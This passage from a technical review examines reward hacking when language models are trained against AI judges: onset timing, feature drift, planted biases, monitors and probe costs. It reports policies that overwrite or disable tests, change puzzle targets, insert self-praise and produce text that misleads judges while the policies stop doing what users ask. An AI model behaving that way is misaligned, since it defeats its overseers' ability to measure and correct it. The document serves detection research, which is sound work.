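Starting frequency made little difference for common words but mattered much more for rare ones. "Midnight" was a fifth as common as "forgotten" but needed only seven more steps, while "Tuesday" was half as common as "copper" and took more than twice as long. This fits Razin and colleagues' analysis, in which a rare response grows slowly at first. The comparison is rough because the words also differ in how well they suit a forest story. The three lowest starting rates also match what one, two and three stories in 640 would give, so the rates may be imprecise.

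"Tuesday" also shows how quickly a rare flaw can spread. At the word's initial rate, the model would have earned about 0.2 rewards for it per step, and would have needed about 1,500 steps to collect the roughly 300 rewards that preceded onset in Lyu and colleagues' runs. Instead, the word reached nearly half of all stories in 100 steps, so a forecast that assumed a constant rate would have predicted onset far too late. However, Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times higher than Lyu and colleagues did, and a single prompt, so the word only had to spread within one kind of story.

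### Difficulty and flaws that good answers can share

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five existing models, tested without further training on Wordle and two other puzzles at five levels of difficulty. The models mostly cheated more as the puzzles got harder.

Prime Intellect found that easy tasks can be risky too. In another set of runs, the model wrote short texts under rules about things like sentence length and commas, with a hidden bonus for the word "silver". When the visible reward required following every rule at once, the model almost never earned it, and half of the responses contained "silver" by step 38. When only the easiest rule counted, the model satisfied it from the start, and "silver" became dominant by step 47. When the reward was the average across seven rules, which the model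 could improve gradually, this took until step 77.

The results differ because a response can exploit one flaw and still be good, but not the other. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a response could contain either a solution or a meaningless string, and on easy problems training favored solutions. A text that follows all the rules can also contain "silver". Once every response follows the rules, only the bonus for "silver" distinguishes them, so training rewards nothing else. A judge that accepts nonsense is probably safer to train against on easy prompts, but a judge that overrates long or flattering answers may not be.

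In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this second kind of flaw with an AI judge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on instruction-following and health questions. The 27-billion-parameter judge gave a bonus for a planted feature: certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478.

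The researchers found that onset depended on whether the feature tended to occur in successful responses. They compared its odds of appearing in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. For self-praise, the odds in successful responses were only a little over half those in unsuccessful ones, and onset came after step 450 on both tasks. For the other four features, the ratio was between 0.86 and 1.09, and onset came between steps 68 and 301. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between the ratio and onset is −0.83. This is promising for a short probe, but the researchers analysed the runs afterwards and did not use the ratio to forecast new ones.

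### When the small model gives the wrong answer

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that experiments on small models alone can't establish whether their results hold at a larger scale. Deng and colleagues did check with larger models, but only from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters within one model family.

Khalifa and colleagues studied another coding task, in which a model could solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the files that checked its solution. They fine-tuned several models on the same data, about 1.2 percent of which was hacks, and then trained them with GRPO. Qwen3-4B stayed below a 20 percent hacking rate, while Qwen3-8B peaked at between 80 and 90 percent. A developer who had used the smaller model to predict the larger one's hacking rate would have badly underestimated it. Larger models did not always hack more, however. Without the fine-tuning,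 the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to hack and the 7-billion-parameter one did not.

The models also hacked in different ways. The 3-billion-parameter model changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach, while the 7-billion-parameter model, after the fine-tuning, disabled the test. The fine-tuning examples may explain this difference better than size does, but a developer who had patched only the small model's method would not have blocked the larger model's.

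The effects of system prompts in Prime Intellect's tests also carried over only partly from a smaller model to a larger one. When the prompt told the model not to write about metals, "silver" took over sooner than with no system prompt, at step 41 instead of 64 for the 1-billion-parameter model and at step 53 instead of 66 for a 3-billion-parameter one. A prompt that allowed the model to optimize for any scoring pattern also led to an earlier takeover in the smaller model, at step 51, but the larger model did not exploit the bonus within 100 steps. Repeated runs vary enough that these differences could be due to chance.

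A small policy may also be unable to produce a flaw that a larger one could. The policy used by Wang, Hao and colleagues produced the rewarded format in only 66 percent of attempts when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features. In training, the format spread unusually slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of the high-scoring responses. It might have spread much faster with a more capable policy.

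### Using the method on an AI judge

SimHack has not been tested on AI judges, and its design makes it harder to apply to them. Deng and colleagues could label every response automatically because they knew the loophole and had hidden tests that identified correct programs. Developers usually use an AI judge because they have no such check. They could still simulate exploitation on a subset of problems with known answers, but the results would apply to the other problems only if the policy behaves similarly on them.

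The three categories would also need to change. SimHack treats "correct" and "hack" as mutually exclusive, but a correct answer can contain self-praise or be too long. A single category for hacks would hide what Lyu and colleagues saw, where one flaw gives way to another that the judge accepts more often. SimHack can handle more categories, but someone has to define them before the reference runs start.

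SimHack also learns influences only for particular prompts and a particular loophole. It has no influence estimates for prompts missing from the small runs, and Deng and colleagues fitted it again for their second loophole. It is therefore better suited to comparing recipes for one judge than to comparing judges. Comparing ten judges with ten reference runs each would take 100 small runs, and a developer could rank the judges by those runs without simulating anything.

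Wang's results offer some support for that simpler approach. Four judges graded both the 0.5- and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and their ranking was the same for each policy, whether by average onset at the lower threshold or by plateau. A random ranking of four judges would match one time in 24. The number of steps did not carry over as well. The larger policy took between 0.9 and 1.8 times as long to reach onset, depending on the judge, so no single conversion factor would have worked. Both policies came from the same family and differed only threefold in size, a much smaller jump than most developers would want to make.

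## How the responses change early and late in training

Developers need labels showing which responses exploit the judge to forecast when exploitation will begin, but they can still measure feature drift without them. The direction of drift is easy to forecast. The timing is much harder, and some of the worst changes appear only after hundreds of steps.

### Measuring drift

The developer starts with a list of traits, which might include the number of words, the number of list items, and whether the response apologizes, praises itself, or attempts the task at all. A program can count most of these, and a language model can label the rest. It is best to fix the list before looking at any optimized responses, because among a hundred traits that haven't changed, about five will seem to have changed by chance at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

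Traits come in different units, so the developer standardizes them. From each response's value, the developer subtracts the starting policy's average for the same prompt, then divides by the typical standard deviation among the starting policy's responses to one prompt. A drift of 0.5 in length then means that responses have become half a standard deviation longer. Comparing within prompts matters because a request for an essay gets a longer answer than a yes-or-no question, and such differences would otherwise hide the judge's effect. For traits that a response either has or lacks, the share of responses with the trait is easier to interpret.

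A comparison between two judges should use the same amount of optimization, because any optimization changes the responses somewhat. That means the same n for best-of-n, and checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the starting policy for training, since one policy may have moved 2 nats by step 100 and another 20. Matching the judge's score is better for comparing best-of-n with training, because training moves the policy much further in KL divergence for the same effect.

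### Reading the direction from one scored batch

In a simple case, the developer can calculate the drift under best-of-n without selecting anything. Suppose that, among the policy's responses to a prompt, the judge's score and the trait have a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation ρ. With both standardized,

trait = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where the noise is independent of the score. Best-of-n keeps the response with the highest score and takes no account of the noise, so the noise still averages zero among the winners. Their average score is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, written m(n) here. The winners' trait therefore shifts by

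drift = ρ × σ × m(n)

where σ is the trait's standard deviation in its own units. The values of m(n) are 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. If response length has a standard deviation of 60 words and a correlation of 0.4 with the judge's score, the winners are longer by 25, 42 and 56 words respectively.

Since m(n) is the same for every trait, going from n = 4 to n = 64 multiplies every drift by 2.3. The direction of each drift and the order of the traits stay the same because they depend on ρ, which the developer can estimate from one batch of ordinary responses that the judge has scored.

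With four responses to each of 300 prompts, or 1,200 in total, the standard error of a correlation calculated within prompts is about 0.03, so even a correlation of 0.1 would be clearly detectable. In the length example, the forecast from this batch would be a drift of 0.94 standard deviations at n = 64, with a standard error of about 0.07. Running best-of-64 on the same prompts would take 19,200 responses and reduce the standard error only to about 0.05.

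The formula fails when the relation between trait and score stops following a straight line at the highest scores. Suppose a flaw appears in half of the responses in the top 1 percent of the judge's scores, and in no others. The flaw appears in 0.5 percent of all responses, and its correlation with the score is 0.19. The table compares the straight-line forecast with the true share of winners that contain the flaw.

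| n | m(n) | Straight-line forecast | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.9% | 7.4% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.6% | 23.7% |

At n = 4 the forecast is nearly perfect, but at n = 64 it is too low by a factor of more than six. Sampling more responses helps here because it shows what the judge's highest-scoring responses look like. But the developer could also have found some evidence of the flaw by sorting the original batch by score. The top 1 percent would be 12 responses, and about six would have the flaw. If the flaw were confined to the top 0.1 percent, the batch would contain only about one response from that range, and only a larger sample would help.

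The help-desk example in the opening section has this kind of bend. Average length rose by 60 words at n = 4, so a straight line would predict a rise of 103 words at n = 16. The actual rise was 140 words, so length increases faster near the top of the judge's scores than in the middle.

The same arithmetic gives a rough check during training. In the Gaussian case, if both are measured in standard deviations, the drift in a trait divided by the rise in the judge's score equals their correlation, ρ. If ρ is 0.4, a rise of 3 standard deviations in the score should come with a rise of 1.2 in length. If length has risen by 2.5 instead, either the relation isn't linear or the policy now writes responses unlike those in the batch. The check assumes that training only makes high-scoring responses more common, which is never quite true, so a mismatch is a reason to read some responses but doesn't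 prove that anything is wrong.

### Small policies lean on simple traits

A developer who measures drift with a small policy may overestimate drift in the simplest traits. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, all of which train on fixed pairs of responses without a separate judge. As the gold reward, they used GPT-4's comparisons of the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

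To find out how much of the training effect was due to length, they sampled responses from each trained model and calculated the log of the ratio of each response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. They then fitted a straight line relating this number to response length. A close fit means that training mostly taught the model to prefer a certain length.

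The fit was much closer for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and it was closer at every size when the training settings kept the model near its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on simple features of the data when it has limited capacity or little freedom to change.

If the same holds for training against a judge, a short probe with a small policy will exaggerate the importance of length, both because the run is short and because the policy is small. Length could dominate the probe's results even if a larger policy would later exploit something subtler, such as an unwarranted tone of authority. But the evidence is indirect, because no judge scored the policy's new responses in these experiments, and a tight limit on divergence is not quite the same as an early stage of training.

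When the researchers added a correction for length to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training, quality still rose and then fell as divergence grew, and the correction may have made the decline worse. If a developer sees length increase in a probe and penalizes it until the drift disappears, the same exploitation may continue through other traits.

### Planted biases that appear early or late

The timing can vary widely, as Wang, Hao and colleagues showed by training a 4-billion-parameter policy against a judge with a planted bias. Their test environment, CHERRL, splits the reward into two parts. One judge scores the response from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria. Another checks only for the planted feature and adds 0.5 if it finds it. The environment records the two parts separately, so the researchers can see how much of a rising reward comes from the bias.

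They define onset by two signals together. The first is the average gap between the total reward and the clean score. With a bonus of 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means a fifth of all responses earn the bonus. The second is the share of top-scoring responses that contain the feature according to a text-matching rule. Either signal could mislead on its own. In the run that rewarded certain words on instruction-following tasks, for instance, some responses already used those words before the policy had learned to exploit them.

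Both signals, smoothed over five steps, have to pass their thresholds at the same step. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with the gap threshold between 0.08 and 0.12 and the share threshold between 15 and 30 percent. They reported the most common step as the onset, along with the earliest and latest. The last column below gives the trained policy's score on a separate benchmark for the same kind of task.

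| Rewarded feature | Task | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone (blessings) | Health | 68 | 68 to 79 | 43.2 |
| Wording | Health | 91 | 91 to 95 | 44.4 |
| Wording | Instructions | 116 | 115 to 161 | 27.3 |
| Format | Instructions | 301 | 301 to 443 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 460 to 466 | 36.1 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 478 to 492 | 23.7 |

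A 50-step probe would have missed all six onsets. A 100-step probe would have caught tone and wording on the health questions, and a 200-step probe would also have caught wording on the instruction tasks. A 300-step probe would have caught nothing more, because it would have ended just before the format onset and more than 150 steps before either self-praise onset. In the two remaining settings, which rewarded blessings on instruction tasks and a format on health questions, the policy never exploited the bonus. The researchers think the policy would have needed much longer to find these features because they were so rare in those settings.

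Self-praise, the flaw that appeared last, did the most damage. Training without a planted bias raised benchmark scores from 42.8 to 47.4 on health and from 31.7 to 33.3 on instructions. The policy that learned to praise itself scored lowest on both tasks, well below its starting scores. A developer who patched the early wording bias and went ahead would have removed one of the milder flaws. Each setting had only one main run, so the order could partly be luck.

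Once exploitation began, it usually spread fast. In the health run that rewarded wording, the share of responses with the rewarded phrase went from 20 to 60 percent in 18 steps. In all six runs except the format run, the share rose by at least 40 percent in the 100 steps after onset. The last reading before onset can therefore look harmless, and a developer who checks a long run only every 100 steps could miss nearly the whole rise.

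The strength of the bias also affects what a short probe can detect. Reducing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 delayed onset for wording on health questions from step 91 to step 133, past the end of a 100-step probe. With a bonus of 1.0, onset came at step 70. For format, onset came at step 316 with a bonus of 0.3, step 301 with 0.5 and step 262 with 1.0, so a 300-step probe would have reached it only with the largest bonus, and only near the end of the probe.

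Scoring a batch of responses might have pointed to self-praise long before training did. Suppose the starting policy praises its own answer in one response in 100. A batch of 1,200 would contain about 12 such responses, and the bonus, worth half the clean judge's scale, would push most of them up the ranking. The developer would learn the direction of the drift, but not that it would take more than 450 steps to appear. Wang, Hao and colleagues did not test this, and it works only if the developer's list of traits includes self-praise.

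The researchers built an agent that searches training logs for features nobody has listed. Its language model could read responses from any step, count phrases and run calculations, but had no access to the clean scores or any hint about the planted feature. Its estimates of onset were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. A simpler monitor using the same language model examined three responses from each of 16 steps, one step at a time, and raised no alarm in three of the runs.

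Comparing responses across training steps seems to matter most. A single response that ends with a friendly offer of further help looks fine, and the problem becomes visible only when nearly every response ends that way. The agent worked on logs that already included the start of the drift, though, so it helps explain drift after it happens but can't forecast it.

### Changes that an early trend would not predict

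A flaw that spreads late in training may have appeared occasionally at the start. Forecasting is harder if the policy later gains an ability it lacked before. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for such changes in simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar treatment and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed reward functions and trained agents of very different sizes on each. In five of the nine cases, larger agents earned less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly as agent size increased, and the agents' behaviour changed at the same point.

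In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller agents merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the many cars on the main road no longer had to slow down, but the average commute got longer because the people on the ramp were stuck. Measurements of how the smaller agents merged would have given no reason to expect larger agents to stop on the ramp.

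An early correlation could also be falsely reassuring. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the flawed reward and the true one within the first 1 percent of training, and again when the flawed reward was at its highest. The correlation was positive in most cases and still high at the later point, yet agents exploited the flawed reward. A correlation describes only the behaviour an agent shows at the time of measurement, and the same limit applies to the ρ that a developer calculates from one batch of responses.

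The networks were small, the rewards were hand-written, and the sudden shifts appeared between separately trained agents of different sizes. These results are most relevant to probes that use a small policy to forecast a large one. The researchers varied the length of training only in the Atari game, where the true reward rose with the flawed one at first and later fell. In four of the nine cases, greater size did no harm, so a sudden shift is a risk but not the usual result.

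Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that responses changed late within single training runs that used AI judges. They trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. A 120-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-120b, was the gold judge and also supplied the labels for training the smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges scored responses immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

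With judges that scored immediately, the policies overoptimized in the usual way, and the gold score eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With the reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster.

When the researchers read one policy's responses, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked, although the scores had made the reasoning judges look successful. In more than 100 examples, it consistently produced text that misled the judges about the quality of the response. This text misled the gold judge too, even after the researchers rewrote that judge's instructions to target the pattern. It also misled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training and preferred this policy's creative writing to a much stronger model's about 90 percent of the time. The policies trained from the other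 two starting models did not do as well in that comparison.

A probe of 300 or even 600 steps would have shown slow, ordinary improvement. Extending it past step 1,000 would not have helped a developer who relied on the gold score, because that score went up when the responses got worse. Any fallible gold model carries this risk, including the one in the scaling experiments, but this case is extreme. Tracking feature drift would have been more useful, since even a crude count of how many responses still attempted the task should have fallen sharply.

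The cause may be that Liu and colleagues had first taught the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When they skipped this step, the policies showed ordinary overoptimization, which the gold judge could detect. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test hardly changed (0.86 with the imitation step and 0.85 without it). A judge that has learned to reason like the gold judge probably shares more of its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits one can exploit both. This gives developers a reason to grade a probe with a model that had no part in training the judge, and to have people read some of the responses.

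### A run that doubled in length and barely changed

Longer training does not always change how often a policy exploits its reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the tests. On an easy set of problems, 60 percent of the unmonitored runs had learned to do this by step 400. To see whether the other runs were merely slower, the researchers continued all the runs on the easy set to step 800. The rate of exploitation and the share of problems solved were nearly identical to those at step 400, with no statistically significant difference.

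This is useful evidence because the researchers extended every run on that set, including those that looked safe. It suggests that a policy can settle on honest solutions and keep producing them, at least for another 400 steps. However, Wong and colleagues did not extend their runs on harder problems, where exploitation was more common and began about 70 steps earlier on average.

The kind of reward may explain why so little changed. A program either passes the tests or fails, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all receive the same reward. Once a policy solves most problems honestly, or overwrites the tests nearly every time, many groups have uniform rewards and little signal remains. An AI judge that gives finely graded scores nearly always ranks some responses above others, so training keeps pushing the policy towards whatever the judge scores higher. A policy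 that has gained all it can from one flaw can then start exploiting another, as in the takeovers that Lyu and colleagues observed.

That explanation is untested, but the results with AI judges are a reason not to reuse the 400-step stopping point. In CHERRL, a run that ended at step 400 would have missed both cases of self-praise. In the experiments with reasoning judges, a run of that length would have ended at least 300 steps before the gold score began its rapid, misleading rise.

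## What probes cost and how much measurement they need

The cost of a probe comes from generating responses, calling the judge, collecting gold labels, updating the policy's weights and repeating runs with new random seeds. The totals in the table are products of these quantities, where P is the number of prompts, n the number of responses to each prompt, T the number of training steps, B the number of responses per step, S the number of seeds, and G the number of gold labels collected at each of H checkpoints.

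| Probe | Responses | Judge calls | Gold labels | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on L labelled responses | 0 | L | L, reusable | 0 |
| Exposure audit: M samples, F flaws, Q problems | M | F × Q | 0 for known flaws | 0 |
| Best-of-n | P × n | P × n | P to P × n | 0 |
| Training runs | T × B × S | T × B × S | G × H × S | T × S |

A best-of-64 probe on 500 prompts takes 32,000 responses. A 300-step GRPO run with 256 responses per step, the size that Lyu and colleagues used, takes 76,800. The probe would generate 42 percent as many responses as the run, so a developer might as well do the run. For a run 100 times longer, the same probe would add only 0.4 percent to the number of responses generated.

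Best-of-n also requires generating fewer responses per judge as the number of judges grows, because ten judges can score the same 32,000 responses. Training runs can't share responses this way, since each judge changes the policy differently. Three 50-step runs for each of ten judges would take 384,000 responses and 1,500 weight updates.

### Estimating every value of k from one batch

A developer can estimate the best-of-k result for every k up to 64 from one batch of n responses per prompt, instead of drawing a new batch for each k. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) derived the method in *WebGPT*, a paper on a model that answers questions by searching the web. It averages the results over every possible group of k responses in the batch.

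Nobody has to list the groups. The developer sorts the responses from the lowest judge score to the highest. The response in position i wins a group if the group contains it and the other k − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. Its share of wins is therefore

(i − 1 choose k − 1) / (n choose k)

The estimate for best-of-k is the average gold reward weighted by these shares. In this example, n is 4:

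| Judge's ranking | Gold reward | Weight, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0.6 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.9 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Highest | 0.5 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| **Estimated gold reward** | | **0.55** | **0.65** | **0.60** | **0.50** |

Four responses are enough to estimate a whole curve for this prompt, including its decline after k = 2. *V-STaR* (2024), a paper on training verifiers, gives the equivalent formula for answers that are either right or wrong.

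The estimate becomes noisier as k approaches n. With n = 64 responses per prompt, the estimate for k = 64 depends on a single response per prompt, while the estimate for k = 16 is about as steady as an average of seven. It therefore helps to draw several times as many responses as the largest k of interest. Estimates for neighbouring values of k are based on mostly the same responses, so the curve can look smooth and still be wrong over a wide range.

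A judge that gives different scores to the same response on different calls adds another error. *Holdout Best-of-N* (2026) points out that selection favours responses that happened to get a lucky score, so the winner's recorded score can rise with n even if all the responses are equally good. With 16 equally good responses and Gaussian scoring noise, the winner's score would be inflated by an average of 1.77 standard deviations of that noise. This would create a gap between proxy and gold reward that isn't caused by the policy exploiting the judge. Scoring each winner once more and using only the new score removes this bias, but requires one extra judge call per prompt for each value of n.

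### Why gold labels can cost more than generation

The full curve needs a gold label for every response, which is 32,000 labels in the example above. At two minutes per label, a person would need more than 1,000 hours. For a single value of k, the developer can instead sample one response per prompt, using the weights from the formula as probabilities, and label only that response. This takes 500 labels, and the estimate is still unbiased, though noisier.

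Labels from a model are much cheaper. Chen and colleagues spent $199 on GPT-4 grades for 25,600 responses, or less than a cent each, even though they averaged ten scores per response. They estimated the same job would cost $61 with Claude 3 Sonnet and $10 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. At these prices, the main concern is whether the labels are accurate enough.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) shows how automated labels can mislead. It compares two ways of getting an image that matches a prompt, either picking the best of 16 images from a base model or taking one image from a version trained with reinforcement learning. People put the trained model 5.5 percentage points ahead. On the same 796 images, the gap was almost twice as large when measured with an object detector similar to the reward used in training, and there was no gap when measured with a vision-language model similar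 to the one that had picked the best of 16.

Each automatic judge favoured the method that relied on a model similar to the judge. A hand check of 50 images that both judges had passed found all 50 correct, so a small check of accepted outputs would not have revealed the problem. Bhatnagar recommends checking the selected images by hand. This also makes sense when probing a language model's judge, because a grader that is accurate on ordinary responses may be wrong about the selected ones.

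The hand checks were a substantial part of the work. The main study generated 258,048 images in about 100 GPU hours, and three volunteers made 6,371 labels. At an assumed 30 seconds per label, the labeling took about 53 hours in total, although the volunteers made only about one label for every 40 images.

A developer can combine model and human labels. A model grades all the selected responses, and people grade a random subset. The developer then corrects the model's overall average by the average difference between the human and model grades on that subset. If the two sets of grades have the same spread and a correlation of 0.7, this takes about 60 percent as many human labels as using people alone for the same precision. The developer has to measure the correlation on the selected responses, since it may be lower there than on ordinary ones.

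### How many labels and samples are enough

Suppose a developer compares the average gold reward of two groups, such as ordinary responses and best-of-16 winners. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of δ standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level, the developer needs about

labels per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 15.7 / δ²

| True difference (standard deviations) | Labels per group |
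|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |

Halving the difference in gold reward between two groups of responses quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it, so a probe can detect serious damage with few labels but needs many more to detect the start of a decline. Using the same prompts in both groups reduces the number needed, because some prompts get better responses than others whatever the judge does. If the gold rewards of the two responses to a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the number of labels.

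Measuring accuracy on right-or-wrong answers takes similar sample sizes. Wang used 200 held-out problems, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Detecting a fall from 60 to 55 percent with the same 80 percent chance would take about 1,530 problems per group. Checking accuracy often doesn't make up for a small sample, and picking the best result makes the error worse. The largest average gain in Wang's judge-trained pairings was 3.7 points, but chance alone could explain it because it was the highest of 20 to 25 checks.

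Rare flaws require many samples even when labels are free. Lyu and colleagues measured a natural rate of 1.1 faulty responses in 10,000. At that rate, 4,000 samples would have only a 35 percent chance of including at least one faulty response. A 95 percent chance would take about 28,000 samples.

Their audit of 4,000 samples, about 5 percent of a run's responses, was enough because any flaw common enough to come first within 300 steps would have appeared about 30 times. But 30 occurrences give only a rough estimate of a flaw's rate, with a relative standard error of 18 percent. Distinguishing two flaws whose rates differ by a factor of 1.3 would take about 230 occurrences of each, or 23,000 samples if each appears in 1 percent of responses. For one pair of flaws with similar rates, Lyu and colleagues doubled the number of samples. In the pairing they dropped, resampling the data preserved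 the disagreement they wanted to test only 55 to 66 percent of the time.

### Computing time in two studies

Auditing all seven judges took Lyu and colleagues about 12 hours on an NVIDIA L4, a modest data-centre GPU. Their main training runs averaged 4.8 hours each on a larger GPU, so comparing the judges through training runs, with three seeds each, would have taken about 100 hours. The whole study took 242 hours. Runs in which the model came to rely on a flaw in the judge averaged 2.7 hours because the responses became shorter, so an unexpectedly fast run may be a warning sign.

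Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU hours for 325 runs. The ten small runs that they fitted SimHack to took about 133 hours, while one run of the larger policy averaged 49. They write the cost of assessing M recipes as

simulation: reference runs + initial sampling + M × (cost of one simulation)

real training: M × (cost of one run)

The simulations run on ordinary processors and use negligible compute. If initial sampling took no compute either, SimHack would start to use less compute than real training at the third recipe. Five real runs of each of the eight test recipes would take about 1,960 hours.

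But initial sampling takes computing time, and Deng and colleagues don't report how much. They drew 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, or just over a million in total. An average run of the larger policy generated roughly 50,000, so sampling produced about 20 times as many responses as a run. Sampling involves no weight updates, though, and one set of samples serves every recipe that starts from the same policy. A developer comparing only a few recipes should still count the sampling time, or try fewer samples.

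Using the smaller policy also reduced compute by less than the difference in size. The larger policy had nearly seven times as many parameters, but each training step took only about 4.6 times as many GPU hours.

### Matching the probe to the decision

**Discarding a bad judge** takes the least evidence. If choosing responses by the judge's score lowers gold reward by half a standard deviation, best-of-16 on 100 prompts will probably reveal the drop. This requires 1,600 responses and 200 gold labels, 100 for the judge's choices and 100 for randomly chosen responses. Each further judge adds 1,600 judge calls and at most 100 gold labels, because the responses and the random group's labels can be reused.

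**Ranking reward models of similar quality** is much harder. Chen and colleagues ranked ten reward models by how highly the gold grader ranked the response each model scored highest. When they used each model's second-highest-scored response instead, one reward model moved from ninth place to second. More labels would reduce the noise, but they would not make a best-of-n ranking match the ranking after training. In the *RewardBench 2* experiment, the two rankings disagreed for most of the decent reward models.

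Comparing rival judges by short training runs takes many seeds. If onset varies by about 25 percent between repeated runs, as it did in Wang's experiments, detecting a 25 percent difference in onset between two judges takes about 20 runs of each. Three or four runs of each are enough if one judge's onset is twice as late. If onset varies by 45 percent, the rough estimate for Deng and colleagues' coding runs, detecting even a twofold difference takes about eight runs of each. A developer who can run only two or three seeds should treat similar judges as tied.

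Setting a stopping point requires runs that last until exploitation begins. Suppose a developer trains m runs with different seeds and plans to stop the real run just before the earliest onset among them. The real run is as likely as any of the others to have the earliest onset, so the chance that it starts exploiting the judge before the planned stop is 1/(m + 1). That risk is 25 percent with three runs and 5 percent with 19.

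Wang's four runs of the smaller policy against the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge crossed the stricter threshold at steps 56, 40, 48 and 34. A developer who had seen only the first three would have planned to stop just before step 40, which would have been too late for the fourth.

Declaring a long run safe takes the most evidence, because the developer has to rule out flaws that no probe has found. As with best-of-n, the developer needs about 3/p responses for a 95 percent chance of sampling a flaw with initial rate p. If a flaw takes over only after the judge has rewarded it about 300 times at its initial rate, the developer needs to sample 1 percent as many responses as the planned run will generate. For a run of 30,000 steps with 256 responses each, that is 76,800 samples, which is feasible.

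The calculation changes if a few early rewards can make a flaw more common. A flaw found in one response in a million would appear about eight times in that run even if training never made it more common. Finding it beforehand would take about 3 million samples, or 39 percent of the run's responses. Somebody would also have to recognize the flaw, which could mean collecting gold labels for a large share of the responses the judge accepts.

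Repeating the whole run gives more direct evidence, but a developer needs 59 full-length runs in a row without exploitation to show with 95 percent confidence that it will occur in fewer than one run in 20. Almost nobody can afford that for a large model, so a developer who needs assurance about a long run has to collect gold labels during the run and be prepared to stop it.
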